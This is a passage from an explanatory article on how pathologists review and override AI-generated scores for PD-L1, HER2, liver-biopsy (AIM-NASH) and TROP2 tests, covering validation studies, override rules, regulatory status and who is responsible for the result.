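| Pathologist first | 45% if the pathologist keeps the first score, up to 55% after revision | Only if the pathologist moves at least halfway to the AI score |
| Side by side | Probably between 45% and 55% | Depends on how far the visible 55% pulls the pathologist's estimate |
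| Accept or reject | 55% after acceptance, 45% after rejection | Depends on whether the pathologist thinks the difference justifies a rejection |
| Independent scores | The second pathologist's score | Depends on the second pathologist |
| Input check | 55% | Yes, unless the pathologist fails the slide or excludes part of the tumor region |

Researchers use the term "weight of advice" for how far a pathologist moves from their first score toward the software's score, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If the pathologist first scores 45% and the software scores 55%, a weight of 0.5 raises the final score to 50%, which makes the patient eligible in this example. If the pathologist sees the software's score from the start, nobody can calculate the weight, because the pathologist has not given a first score without it.

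Which slides are flagged also depends on how disagreement is defined. A rule that flags scores on opposite sides of the cut-off would flag this slide, but the angiosarcoma study's rule would not, because it requires a gap of more than 10 points and the gap here is exactly 10.

Even under the input check, the pathologist can change the outcome. Say the software counted 5,500 stained cells out of 10,000, or 55%, but 1,200 of the stained cells were a clump of immune cells. Excluding the clump gives 4,300 ÷ 8,800, or 49%, and the patient is no longer eligible. That correction is proper, but a pathologist who has seen the 55% score and thinks it too high could get the same result by excluding a patch of strongly stained tumor. A laboratory that restricts overrides should therefore also record changes to the scored region.

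None of the arrangements shows whether 45% or 55% is closer to the truth.

### Should pathologists be free to override the score?

The argument for restricting overrides is that pathologists disagree with one another. Karan Arora of Leica Biosystems told R&D World that AI can standardize scoring across sites because the software's score doesn't depend on where the slide is read. If every pathologist can replace the AI score with their own estimate, the result again depends on who reads the slide. Training may not remove the disagreement. Aleksandra Zuraw, host of the Digital Pathology Podcast, recalls PD-L1 courses in which half the room put borderline slides above the cut-off and half below, however long the training lasted.

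However, if nobody can overrule the software, its scores go straight to the oncologist, including those from badly stained or badly scanned slides, which PathAI warns in its manual may be wrong. Maniewski, Borowczak and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical relevance of AI-based PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, also caution that replacing expert assessment with AI requires rigorous validation.

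The Virtuoso study gives some idea of how consistently pathologists score when they can override the software. Three pathologists read up to 120 breast cancer specimens, in results republished by Innolitics. Pairs of pathologists agreed on whether a specimen was positive (2+ or 3+) 85–90% of the time with a microscope, 90–92% on a screen without the software's score, and 93–95% with the score. Agreement was therefore higher with the score even though pathologists could override it, but about half of the improvement over the microscope came from reading on a screen. Ibex, which sells HER2 software, reports a larger rise in agreement, from 77.3% to 94.1%.

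But the Virtuoso pathologists' readings also shifted mostly from positive to negative. Of 178 readings that were positive under the microscope, 45 became negative with the software, while 1 of 179 negative readings became positive. When the pathologists read on a screen without the score, 31 of 179 positives had already become negative, so the software was not the only cause. The study used the microscope readings as the correct answers, but they may have been wrong. If they were right, the power to override the software did not protect those patients, and some with a true score of 2+ would have missed the follow-up gene test.

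Limiting overrides by size reduces variation but lets some software errors through. Suppose pathologists' unaided reads of a slide are centered on its true score of 53%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The table shows how often the pathologist would report a score on the wrong side of the 50% cut-off when the software is right, and how often the pathologist would restore the patient's eligibility when the software wrongly reports 38%.

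| When the pathologist's own read replaces the AI score | AI score 53%: wrongly ineligible | AI score 38%: eligibility rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 37% | 63% |
| Only if the gap exceeds 10 points | 13% | 63% |
| Only if the gap exceeds 20 points | 1% | 29% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the 10-point limit prevents most of the harm from free override and still catches the 15-point software error as often. It is less effective for smaller errors. If the software had reported 48%, pathologists would correct 29% of readings under the 10-point limit, compared with 63% under free override. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that seeing the AI score doesn't affect the pathologist's own estimate.

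Some tools already restrict or discourage pathologists from overriding the AI score. AIM-NASH, the liver-biopsy tool for drug trials that PathAI (2026) calls AIM-MASH AI Assist, has a two-point rule for rejecting scores. Roche plans a milder restraint for TROP2, asking pathologists to give a reason when they override a score.

The reason for an override matters at least as much as its size. A pathologist might reject a software score of 55% because the control tissue failed to stain, a fault that a colleague could confirm. Changing the score to 45% because the tumor looks less brown replaces one estimate with another, and a colleague might well give a third. A sensible policy would let the pathologist reject a score for an identifiable fault and record why, but send differences of estimate near the cut-off to a second pathologist.

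Such a policy has to fit the product's instructions. FDA's summary for Virtuoso describes the software as an aid that makes no independent interpretations, so a laboratory could not simply declare the software's score final. The policy also offers little protection when the software misses faint cells across a whole slide, because a pathologist who suspects that error may not be able to point to one specific fault.

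## Accept-or-reject review in liver biopsy trials

The best documented accept-or-reject procedure is the one for AIM-NASH, PathAI's software for grading liver biopsies in drug trials. AIM-NASH is not a companion diagnostic, but its procedure is public because PathAI asked the European Medicines Agency to qualify the tool, and the agency published its assessment as *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025).

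The trials test drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which the liver builds up fat and becomes inflamed and scarred. Doctors called the disease non-alcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH) until 2023, which is why the AI scoring tool is named AIM-NASH. It produces four scores.

| Score | What it grades | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | Fat in the liver cells | 0–3 |
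| Lobular inflammation | Clusters of immune cells in the liver tissue | 0–3 |
| Ballooning | Swollen, damaged liver cells | 0–2 |
| Fibrosis | Scarring, from none (0) to cirrhosis (4) | 0–4 |

The scores for steatosis, lobular inflammation and ballooning add up to the NAS, an activity score from 0 to 8. Pathologists stage fibrosis separately, on a second slide with a different stain. Trials commonly admit only patients with a NAS of at least 4 and at least 1 point on each component, and also set limits on the fibrosis stage.

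In many of these trials, two pathologists score each biopsy and a third settles disagreements. AIM-NASH replaces that panel with software and one pathologist, whose review therefore matters more than any one panel member's did.

The software uses one set of neural networks to label each pixel as fat, inflammation, scar and so on, which produces the overlays. A second set turns the pattern of labels into the four scores. PathAI trained this second set on scores from ten liver pathologists, and the networks learned each pathologist's tendency to score high or low so that the final score could leave it out. A reviewer can check the overlay and grade the slide by eye, but can't retrace how the software got from the overlay to its scores.

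### The procedure

1. The pathologist checks whether the tissue, stain and scan are good enough to score, and looks for signs of other disease.
2. The pathologist reviews each of the four AI scores, with the overlays on or off.
3. If the pathologist is within one point of the AI on every score, they record their agreement and sign out the case.
4. If the pathologist differs from the AI by two points or more on any score, they reject that score and the case goes to a second pathologist.
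5. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

In the fourth step, as described in *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2025), the second pathologist independently reviews the disputed AI score. If the second pathologist agrees with the first pathologist's score, it becomes final. If the second pathologist agrees with the AI score or prefers another, the two pathologists confer. The European Medicines Agency leaves the procedure after a rejection to each trial's protocol, so the details may vary.

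The first step is an important safeguard, and it gives the pathologist the most freedom because there is no points threshold for rejecting a bad sample. In its *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), PathAI told the regulator that AIM-NASH "always returns a score if tissue is present". That was slightly too strong, since the software gave no score for seven blurred slides in the largest validation study. PathAI also listed conditions not covered during the software's development, including tissue from other organs, biopsies in many fragments and slides with very little usable tissue. The regulator considered these gaps fairly unimportant because a qualified pathologist always takes part, but that reasoning fails if the pathologist hurries through the sample check.

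The two-point threshold is meant to stop individual pathologists' habits from affecting the scores. It also means that software scores most slides, while two people score the rejected ones. The agency therefore advises drug developers to check whether the drug's measured effect changes when they use the AI scores for the rejected slides as well.

### What the two-point rule lets through

Under the procedure, a pathologist accepts an AI score that is "within +/- 1 point per individual feature" of their own. The opinion doesn't state which score is recorded when the two differ by one point. Presumably the AI score is kept, which is consistent with the validation results.

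Small differences can then add up. Suppose the AI and the pathologist grade the same biopsy as follows.

| | AI score | Pathologist's own grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lobular inflammation | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ballooning | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| NAS | 3 | 6 | 3 |

No component differs by two points, and the rule sets no limit on the difference in the total, so nothing triggers a rejection. In a trial that requires a NAS of at least 4, a score of 3 excludes the patient, although the pathologist would have given a 6. If the two sets of scores were swapped, a patient whose disease the pathologist considers too mild would enter the trial.

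Close to the threshold, a one-point difference can change whether a patient qualifies. If the pathologist differed from the AI only on steatosis, the NAS would be 4 instead of 3 and the patient would qualify.

A pathologist who habitually grades high would produce the pattern in the table, and in that case the rule correctly keeps the AI score. But if the software graded ballooning one point too low on every slide, a reviewer who followed the rule could never correct the error.

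Ballooning has only three grades, 0 to 2, so an AI score of 1 is always within one point of the pathologist's own score. The pathologist can therefore never reject a 1 for being wrong, only because of a problem with the sample. AIM-NASH gave a ballooning score of 1 to about four in ten of the slides that PathAI used to test repeatability.

A one-point difference can also decide whether a patient counts as improved, because trials often define improvement as a fall in fibrosis of at least one stage. If a patient starts at stage 3, and after treatment the AI reports stage 2 while the pathologist still sees stage 3, the patient has improved by the AI's score but not by the pathologist's. Under the rule, the two scores still count as agreeing.

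If a companion diagnostic used the same rule and allowed a one-step difference on the HER2 scale, an AI score of 0 would stand even if the pathologist's score was 1+. Some patients would then lose access to Enhertu.

### The software without a pathologist

PathAI first tested the algorithm alone. Three laboratories scanned about 150 cases, all on the same model of scanner, to see whether the algorithm gave the same biopsy the same grade each time. The table compares the results with how often pairs of pathologists agreed.

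| Score | AI, same scanner on three days | AI, three sites | Pairs of pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 93% | 85.6% | 70.3% |
| Lobular inflammation | 96% | 84.7% | 45.3% |
| Ballooning | 96% | 91.2% | 55.6% |
| Fibrosis | 93% | 86.8% | 61.5% |

The largest gap is for lobular inflammation, where pathologists matched each other less than half the time. Even so, PathAI wanted to show that the software's agreement across sites was above 85%, but after accounting for statistical uncertainty, it met that target only for ballooning. For the other three scores, the true figure could be as low as about 80%.

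The model is locked and gave identical scores when PathAI ran it five times, so the disagreement across sites must come from the scans. For every score except ballooning, two scans of the same glass slide received different grades about one time in seven. PathAI argued that in a real trial the pathologist could ask for a new stain or scan. That helps when an image is visibly poor, but a reviewer who sees one acceptable scan cannot know that another would have received a different grade.

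The table also compares the software with itself and pathologists with each other, so it measures only consistency. To measure accuracy, PathAI used about 600 biopsies and a reference standard from panels of two liver pathologists, with a third to break ties. The software's weighted kappa with the panel was 0.60 for ballooning, against 0.43 for pathologists working alone. The software and the pathologists differed little on lobular inflammation (0.41 against 0.40) and fibrosis (0.65 against 0.63), and the software did slightly worse on steatosis (0.68 against 0.72).

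The algorithm can also change the apparent result of a trial. When PathAI rescored a phase 2 trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the treated and placebo groups differed significantly on the AI scores but not on the original pathologist's scores. This reanalysis of a finished trial can't show which scores were right, although less noisy scoring could well uncover a real effect. It also isn't evidence about accept-or-reject review, because no pathologist reviewed the AI scores.

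### The overlays

PathAI tested the overlays separately. For each feature, three liver pathologists examined 160 regions, each half a millimeter square. They judged whether the overlay had missed too much of the feature and whether it had marked too much.

PathAI tested the overlays for marking too much and for missing features. The target for each test was 85%, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above it. All the overlays passed the test for marking too much. On missed features, the overlays for steatosis, lobular inflammation and fibrosis passed with 94% to 97%. The ballooning overlay scored 87% but failed because the lower end of its confidence interval was 83%.

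The average combines different results from the three pathologists. Two found the ballooning overlay adequate in 96% and 94% of the regions where they saw ballooning, and the third in only 72%. The third pathologist also saw ballooning in more regions (111, compared with 92 and 71 for the other two). All three saw ballooning in just 65 of the 118 regions where at least one did. The software may overlook one kind of ballooned cell, or the third pathologist may call too many cells ballooned. The study had no independent standard for deciding between these explanations.

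The European Medicines Agency concluded that the overlay study had formally failed, but it accepted the overlays, reasoning that ballooning is notoriously hard to judge and that the pathologist also reads the slide.

The way PathAI chose the regions may also have made the software look better than it is. PathAI used the software's own output as a rough guide to find candidate regions, and a pathologist who couldn't see the overlays then selected from them. The sample may therefore include few regions where the software missed a feature completely.

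Reviewers in the main validation study, described below, also rated how useful the overlays were. They rated the ballooning overlay highest, calling it "useful" or "very useful" 44% of the time, compared with roughly 35% for steatosis and fibrosis. But the overlay had its weakest result on ballooning, and a reviewer who looks mainly at the highlighted cells is unlikely to find the ones the overlay missed.

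### Assisted reads

The main study tested the whole procedure on 1,501 biopsies from three completed drug trials. Six expert liver pathologists reviewed the AI scores, and each biopsy had one assisted read. Eight pathologists scored the biopsies without the software, giving each biopsy at least three independent reads. The two groups overlapped, since some slides had an assisted and an independent read from the same pathologist. Panels again supplied the reference standard, and Pulaski and colleagues report that five pathologists in total contributed to it.

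The table shows weighted kappas for agreement with the reference standard. Assisted reads counted as non-inferior if their kappa was less than 0.1 below that of the independent reads, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

| Score | Independent reads | Assisted reads | AI alone | Assisted compared with independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 | Non-inferior |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 | Superior |
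| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 | Superior |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 | Non-inferior |

Pathologists agreed more closely with the panel on the two features they find hardest when they used the software. Agreement without the software was low, though, and the 0.42 they reached with it for inflammation is still only moderate.

The AI-alone column shows that adding a pathologist raised the kappa by 0.003 or less on three of the scores and by 0.017 on fibrosis. On slides that were good enough to score, nearly all of the improvement over independent reads came from the software. The pathologist would have to contribute mainly by screening out bad samples, which these kappas don't measure.

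Assisted reads also did better on the combinations of scores that trials use. For a NAS of at least 4 with at least 1 point on each component, the kappa was 0.63, compared with 0.51 for independent reads. For resolution of the disease, which requires no ballooning and little or no inflammation, the kappa was 0.53, compared with 0.37.

The results for fibrosis were weaker. For separating stages 0 and 1 from the rest, assisted reads had a kappa of 0.50, against 0.54 for unassisted reads, and the uncertainty in the difference extended past the 0.1 margin. At stages 2 and 3, which many trials recruit, AIM-NASH correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients whom the panel had placed there, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the others. A trial that relied on it could therefore enroll more patients whose fibrosis is too mild or too advanced. The European Medicines Agency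 did not determine whether this was due to chance or a systematic property of the tool.

The agency also questioned the comparison with individual pathologists, because the tool is meant to replace a panel. PathAI responded by combining the independent reads into a second panel and comparing that with the first. In this comparison, assisted reads no longer had an advantage on inflammation (0.43, versus 0.44 for the second panel). They stayed slightly ahead on ballooning and trailed by 0.07 to 0.09 on steatosis and fibrosis, which was still within the margin. Using one pathologist with AIM-NASH therefore gives results fairly close to a panel's and takes much less pathologist time.

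### Why there were so few rejections

According to the opinion, PathAI monitors rejections and has so far recorded them "in negligible numbers only". In the main study, two-point disagreements ranged from 0.27% of cases for steatosis (about 4 biopsies) to 1.83% for fibrosis (about 26). One-point disagreements were far more common, at 15% to 22% depending on the score.

AIM-NASH gave the same fibrosis stage as the panel, the reference standard, in 63.5% of cases, so the low rejection rate does not mean that the software is nearly always right. Reviewers disagreed by two stages in fewer than 2% of cases.

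The tolerance explains much of the gap. If a one-point difference had been enough for a rejection, at least 22% of the biopsies would have gone to a second pathologist. Large differences are also rare among pathologists who work without software, so even an attentive reviewer would seldom have grounds to reject a score. In the earlier accuracy study, independent reads matched the panel's fibrosis stage 56.4% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.63. If those readers used the five stages about as often as the panel did, these figures imply that only about 2% of their reads were two or more stages off.

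Passive reviewing may also have contributed. In the main study, independent reads differed from the panel's fibrosis stage about 46% of the time, so even an AI that always matched the panel would have differed from an unaided pathologist in nearly half the cases. Yet reviewers who could see the AI score disagreed with it in at most about 24% of cases. Either seeing the score moved their judgment toward it, or they didn't bother to record small differences. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the opinion doesn't explain how the study recorded disagreements, and on most slides the assisted and independent reads came from different people. The reviewers were not wholly passive, since they did record some disagreements.

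Reviewers seem to have noted their one-point disagreements with the AI score but left it in place, as the rule requires. When several pathologists reviewed the same AI scores on 79 slides, their final scores for lobular inflammation were identical (a kappa of 1 for every pair), and the kappas for the other features ranged from 0.91 to 1. If two reviewers had each independently changed 15% of the scores by one point, their final scores would have differed on about a quarter of the slides.

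The near-perfect agreement therefore results partly from the rule, and a laboratory should not treat it as independent confirmation of the software by several experts. A low rejection count is equally weak evidence that the review was careful.

### Who produced the evidence

PathAI designed the validation studies, ran them on its own platforms and recruited the pathologists. It chose the panel members partly based on their earlier liver work for the company. The eight independent readers came from its network of contracted pathologists, as did the ten whose scores trained the software. If people in that network share grading habits, the software may agree with the panel more closely than it would with outside experts. The paper by Pulaski and colleagues went through peer review at *Nature Medicine*, but its first and corresponding authors worked at PathAI.

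The regulator noticed that PathAI had left out biopsies with missing scores, and asked for a new analysis. PathAI then assumed the worst possible AI score and the best possible pathologist's score wherever one was missing. AIM-NASH remained non-inferior on every feature except steatosis in the smaller accuracy study, where it narrowly failed. The regulator also observed that published studies had found higher agreement on fibrosis and steatosis than AIM-NASH achieved. It accepted that differences between the studies could explain this, but wrote that some questions about clinical meaning remained. All the validation data came from the United States, and the regulator recommended including pathologists from other regions in any future validation.

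In May 2026, Roche agreed to buy PathAI for $750 million plus up to $300 million in milestone payments. Roche expected to complete the purchase in the second half of the year, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss pharma firm Roche acquires AI specialist PathAI*. As of early October, there appears to be no report that it has done so. The sale would put AIM-NASH under the same owner as the planned TROP2 companion diagnostic.

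## TROP2: a score the pathologist cannot recompute by eye

A pathologist can check an AIM-NASH score by grading the same biopsy by eye, but can't do this with the TROP2 test that Roche and AstraZeneca are developing for the lung cancer drug Datroway. Its result depends on the ratio between two stain densities in each of thousands of tumor cells, and nobody can judge that ratio precisely enough by looking. Unlike AIM-NASH, the test is meant to become a companion diagnostic, but doctors can't yet use it to choose treatment.

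Like Enhertu, Datroway (datopotamab deruxtecan) uses an antibody to carry a chemotherapy drug to the tumor. The antibody attaches to TROP2, a protein found both on the surface of and inside the cells of most lung tumors. The cell has to take in the antibody before the chemotherapy can be released, according to The ASCO Post's *Using TROP2 Expression to Predict Outcomes in Advanced NSCLC*. TROP2 that stays on the surface may therefore contribute little to the drug's effect, while TROP2 inside the cell may be a sign that the cell takes it in. AstraZeneca, which develops Datroway with Daiichi Sankyo, designed a scoring method called quantitative continuous scoring (QCS) around this mechanism.

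### How the software calculates the score

Montezuma and colleagues give the formula and both cut-offs. The calculation has six steps.

1. The software finds the tumor cells across the whole slide.
2. It outlines the membrane and the cytoplasm (the cell's interior, apart from the nucleus) of each one.
3. It measures the optical density (OD) of the brown stain in both places. OD is a logarithmic measure of how much light the stain blocks. At 0.3, half the light gets through, and at 1.0, a tenth.
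4. It calculates the normalized membrane ratio (NMR) for each cell.
5. It counts the cell if the NMR is 0.56 or less.
6. It calls the tumor positive if at least 75% of the tumor cells count.

NMR = membrane OD ÷ (membrane OD + cytoplasm OD)

With PD-L1 and HER2, more membrane staining makes a patient more likely to qualify. With TROP2, a cell counts toward qualifying only if its membrane isn't much darker than its interior. The table gives worked examples for five invented cells.

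| Cell | Membrane OD | Cytoplasm OD | NMR | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, dark all over | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.500 | Yes |
| B, pale all over | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.500 | Yes |
| C, dark membrane | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.667 | No |
| D | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.556 | Yes |
| E | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.565 | No |

Three of the five cells count, so a tumor with these proportions would score 60%, which is negative. On a slide with 10,000 tumor cells, the patient would be positive if 7,600 cells counted, but not if 7,400 did.

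Cells A and B have the same ratio, although A is far darker. The overall darkness of a slide, which a pathologist notices first, therefore has no direct effect on the score. Cells D and E fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, but D's membrane lets through 31.6% of the light and E's 30.2%, a difference too small for a person to see in one cell, let alone in thousands.

The published cut-off of 0.56 is slightly rounded. Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca outlines AI-enabled TROP2 biomarker strategy for Daiichi ADC* gives it as 0.5585. A cell with a membrane density of 0.52 and a cytoplasm density of 0.41 has an NMR of 0.559, so it counts under the rounded cut-off but not under the exact one. Daiichi Sankyo's *TROPION-Lung17 TROP2 Biomarker Directed Phase 3 Trial of DATROWAY® Initiated in Patients* describes a positive tumor as one in which at least 75% of cells have more TROP2 in the cytoplasm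 than in the membrane. If this refers to density, it is a simplification, because a cell can still count when its membrane is about a quarter denser than its cytoplasm, as in cell D.

### Faults that favor a positive result

Because the NMR is a ratio, it stays the same if a weak batch of stain lowers both densities by a fifth. Several other faults don't cancel out, and the formula shows whether each one raises or lowers the NMR.

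A cell with a membrane density of 0.26 and a cytoplasm density of 0.20 has an NMR of 0.565. If background stain adds 0.05 to both densities, the NMR falls to 0.554, which is low enough for the cell to count. A badly drawn outline can also lower the NMR enough for a cell to count, because a stained membrane is only a few pixels wide on a scan. If the true densities are 0.53 and 0.40, the NMR is 0.570, but it drops to 0.554 if a quarter of the pixels labeled as membrane are really cytoplasm. Blur also mixes the two compartments.

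All these faults pull the ratio toward 0.5, which is on the positive side of the cut-off, so they wouldn't average out over many cells and would tend to make patients eligible who shouldn't be. A failed stain could be worse, because a faint, even background would give every cell an NMR near 0.5, whereas a failed stain on a PD-L1 slide gives a score of 0%. The software may well refuse to score cells with too little stain, but the formula alone doesn't prevent this error. These errors follow from the arithmetic, which doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

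### Does the score predict who benefits?

In TROPION-PanTumor01, the first trial of Datroway in people, pathologists gave tumors an H-score, which runs from 0 to 300 and combines the percentage of stained cells with the strength of the stain. Montezuma and colleagues report no clear correlation between that score and response to the drug. This failure of manual scoring led to the search for a new score.

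The main evidence for the NMR comes from a later trial, TROPION-Lung01, in patients whose lung cancer had already been treated. It randomly assigned 299 patients to Datroway and 305 to docetaxel, a standard chemotherapy, according to the review *Antibody–Drug Conjugates Beyond HER2 in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer (NSCLC)*. Doctors enrolled them regardless of TROP2. The first row of the table comes from another review, *Innovative use of therapeutic antibodies in lung cancer*, and the other rows come from a third, *Antibody drugs conjugates in non–small cell lung cancer*. A hazard ratio below 1 favors Datroway.

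| Patients and outcome | Median, Datroway and docetaxel | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All, progression or death | 4.4 and 3.7 months | 0.75 (0.62–0.91) |
| All, death from any cause | – | 0.94 (0.78–1.14) |
| Nonsquamous, progression or death | 5.5 and 3.6 months | 0.63 (0.51–0.79) |
| Squamous, progression or death | 2.8 and 3.9 months | 1.41 (0.95–2.08) |

Datroway delayed progression slightly but didn't significantly lengthen survival. Researchers then applied the NMR retrospectively to patients with usable tissue. BioSpace's *AstraZeneca, Daiichi Sankyo Turn to AI to Explain Phase III NSCLC Miss* reports that Datroway cut the risk of progression or death by 43% in score-positive patients (hazard ratio 0.57).

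That hazard ratio is clearly better than the 0.75 for all patients, but some of the improvement may reflect tumor type. ILCN's *Analysis of Membrane-Bound TROP2 in TROPION-Lung01 Underscores Seminal Advance in Lung Cancer* reports that 66% of nonsquamous tumors were positive, a higher rate than among squamous tumors. Choosing score-positive patients therefore also excludes many with squamous tumors, for which Datroway looked no better than docetaxel and possibly worse. A pathologist can tell the two types apart without this software, and the hazard ratio for nonsquamous disease alone is already 0.63.

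The press reports also differ on which patients the 43% refers to. Applied Clinical Trials (2024) attributes it to nonsquamous patients. If that is correct, the fair comparison is 0.57 against 0.63, and the score adds rather little. If BioSpace is correct, the gain within nonsquamous disease could be larger. Comparing score-positive and score-negative patients within the nonsquamous group would settle the question.

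Response rates have been confused in a similar way. Montezuma and colleagues attribute rates of 32.7% and 10.3% to TROPION-PanTumor01, but the abstract they cite is about TROPION-Lung01. The figures probably compare Datroway with docetaxel among score-positive patients. *TROP2 Membrane Ratio Effectively Predicts Dato-DXd Outcomes in NSCLC* (Inman, 2024) describes that comparison. Anyone who read the figures as comparing score-positive with score-negative patients would misjudge how well the score separates the two groups.

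Daiichi Sankyo says exploratory analyses of two phase 2 trials also linked a positive score to better outcomes. But everyone in those analyses took Datroway, and patients with a positive score might do better on any treatment, so the link is weak evidence that the score identifies who benefits from the drug.

In lung cancers with an EGFR mutation, however, patients benefited from Datroway whatever their score, according to OncLive's *Dato-DXd Confers Clinical Benefit Regardless of TROP2 NMR Status in EGFR-Mutant NSCLC* (2026). The United States has approved the drug for no other kind of lung cancer, so lung cancer patients who currently receive it there don't need the test.

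### Prospective trials and regulatory status

Two phase 3 trials should provide stronger evidence, though on different questions. TROPION-Lung17, which Daiichi Sankyo announced in January 2026, will randomly assign about 400 previously treated patients to Datroway or docetaxel. All must have nonsquamous, NMR-positive tumors without a mutation that another drug could target. The trial can show whether Datroway works better than docetaxel in these patients, but not whether the score was needed to find them, because it excludes patients with a negative score.

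AVANZAR, a trial of Datroway combined with other drugs as a first treatment, enrolls both score-positive and score-negative patients. Its main analyses cover all patients with nonsquamous tumors and the score-positive patients among them, so it allows the missing comparison. Oncology Pipeline's *Datroway and Trodelvy's new breast cancer battle* lists the trial's results as due in the second half of 2026, a year later than first planned.

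In April 2025, Roche announced that FDA had granted the test a breakthrough device designation, which gives a company more contact with FDA and a faster review. Landon Inge, Roche's medical affairs lead, says in the company's interview about the test that the designation is "not an approval" and doesn't guarantee one. It covers a complete system made up of the staining kit and instrument, the scanner, the image management software and the algorithm, according to Fierce Biotech's *Roche receives FDA breakthrough label for AI-powered lung cancer companion diagnostic test*.

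In January 2026, Daiichi Sankyo still called the test investigational. In March, OncLive's *Real-World Concordance and the Path to Clinical Validation for TROP2 NMR* (2026) described the NMR as research-use-only and still needing clinical validation in phase 3 trials. As of early October, there appear to be no news reports of an FDA approval. Roche plans to launch the companion diagnostic in the first quarter of 2027, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *AI Guest Column* (2026). ChatGPT wrote that column from a transcript of a Roche investor event, so the date needs confirmation from Roche.

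### What the pathologist checks

The planned workflow is close to an input check, although the pathologist still gives the final sign-off. Roche says technicians can't check the tumor region because deciding which areas to exclude takes a pathologist's knowledge of tissue.

As with PD-L1, the region check can change the result. If 7,400 of 10,000 tumor cells have a low NMR, the patient is negative at 74%. Wrongly including 600 normal lung cells that also have a low NMR would raise the result to 75.5%, which is positive.

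Roche describes the region check and the sign-off in most detail. The table adds the checks that any stained and scanned slide needs.

| Stage | What the pathologist can check | What the pathologist can't verify by eye |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen | Whether there is enough preserved tumor | How well the laboratory handled the tissue before staining |
| Stain | Whether the control tissue stained as expected | Whether slight background has shifted the ratios |
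| Scan | Focus, air bubbles, folds | Whether a second scan would give the same result |
| Tumor region | Whether it includes normal tissue, dead tissue or artifacts | Whether the software classified every cell correctly |
| Cell outlines | Whether they look plausible on a few cells | Whether they are a pixel off across the slide |
| Densities and ratios | Extreme cases, such as a dark membrane around a pale interior | Whether a cell is at 0.55 or 0.57 |
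| Release of the result | Whether the percentage matches the positive or negative call | Whether the percentage is right |

A reviewer who sees a mostly brown tumor with a PD-L1 score of 5% knows that something has gone wrong. Reviewers mostly can't make this rough check for TROP2, because dark and pale tumors can have the same NMR. A tumor whose cells have sharply outlined membranes and clear interiors should not be positive, but most errors won't be so obvious.

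HMP Global Learning Network's *TROP2 Evaluation by Quantitative Continuous Scoring* (2025) describes an early reproducibility study in which 30 pathologists at ten sites used the research version on 64 samples, and their results agreed 99.9% of the time. If each pathologist analyzed every sample, about two of the 1,920 results disagreed with the rest. Agreement was much higher than in Cooper and colleagues' PD-L1 study, but the pathologists in that study were estimating a percentage, while the TROP2 pathologists were checking a region for software to measure.

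The study's presenter, Fernando Lopez-Rios, and his colleagues took the result as evidence of robustness. It suggests that the choice of region adds little variation, but one would expect the same result if the pathologists rarely changed the region or if few of the samples were near 75%. It is weaker evidence about differences in staining between laboratories, which Lopez-Rios, Bléchet and Bryant have since examined in a study of the complete workflow in ordinary laboratories.

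### Who is responsible for the number?

The developers' best argument is that a score pathologists can check has already been tried, and it didn't identify the patients who respond. Requiring pathologists to verify every number could therefore leave no useful test. Inge also points out that pathologists corrected the software's outlines of cells, nuclei, cytoplasm and membranes during training, so much of the human checking happens before the software scores a patient's slide. The argument depends on the evidence that the NMR predicts benefit, which is still mostly retrospective.

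Montezuma and colleagues also draw an analogy with molecular tests, whose results pathologists already report without verifying each one because they trust the validation of the whole assay. The analogy is reasonable but limited. A laboratory can often confirm a mutation with a second sequencing method. The NMR is harder to confirm because the software's own outlines and densities define it, and pathologists can't see it, so a panel of them can't supply a reference standard.

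The objection is that a pathologist who signs the result appears to vouch for it, and a patient who gets the wrong drug may well blame the pathologist. Yet the pathologist could not have noticed that the software had put thousands of cells slightly on the wrong side of the 0.56 cutoff. Montezuma and colleagues say liability for such errors still needs a clear definition. They note that responsibility may extend to developers and manufacturers when software replaces part of a human decision, but the law on this is unsettled.

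It would be fairer to divide responsibility by what each party can control. The pathologist would answer for the specimen, the control tissue and the tumor region, the laboratory for running the system as instructed, and the manufacturer for the calculation. This division wouldn't decide a lawsuit, but the report to the oncologist could then list what the pathologist checked, so that the signature isn't mistaken for a second opinion on the score.

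The calculation still has to be checked, and the simplest way to do this without relying on the eye is to scan the slide again. If one scan gives 76% and the next gives 74%, the laboratory knows that the result is uncertain. It needs a rule for such cases before it makes the second scan, because choosing between the scans without one is a hidden override. Rescanning can't reveal a constant error, because both scans would share it.

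Control slides can catch some constant errors, but checking only that the tissue turns brown isn't enough. A useful control would have many cells with known ratios close to 0.56, and would go through the same stainer, scanner and software as the patients' slides. If the share of its cells that count toward the score drifted, the laboratory could stop and investigate. Comparisons between laboratories serve a similar purpose. AstraZeneca's *Trop2 NMR concordance study* lists a planned multi-center study of 3,400 lung cancer patients, due to finish in June 2027.

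Only patient outcomes can show whether the score predicts response to the drug, but they accumulate far too slowly to protect patients from a fault at one laboratory. Suppose a third of truly positive patients respond, compared with 15% of negative ones, and a laboratory's scanner makes 10 out of every 50 positive results wrong. About 15 of those 50 patients would respond, instead of the 17 expected if every result were correct, and chance alone often moves such a count by three or more. Detecting the problem would require pooled data from many laboratories.

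Roche's plans to split the work between sites make the control slide even more important. Inge says one site could stain and scan a slide while another analyzes it. The pathologist who approves the tumor region might then work away from the laboratory that stained the tissue, and would need to see that laboratory's control on screen before releasing the result.

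## Testing whether AI assistance makes pathologists agree

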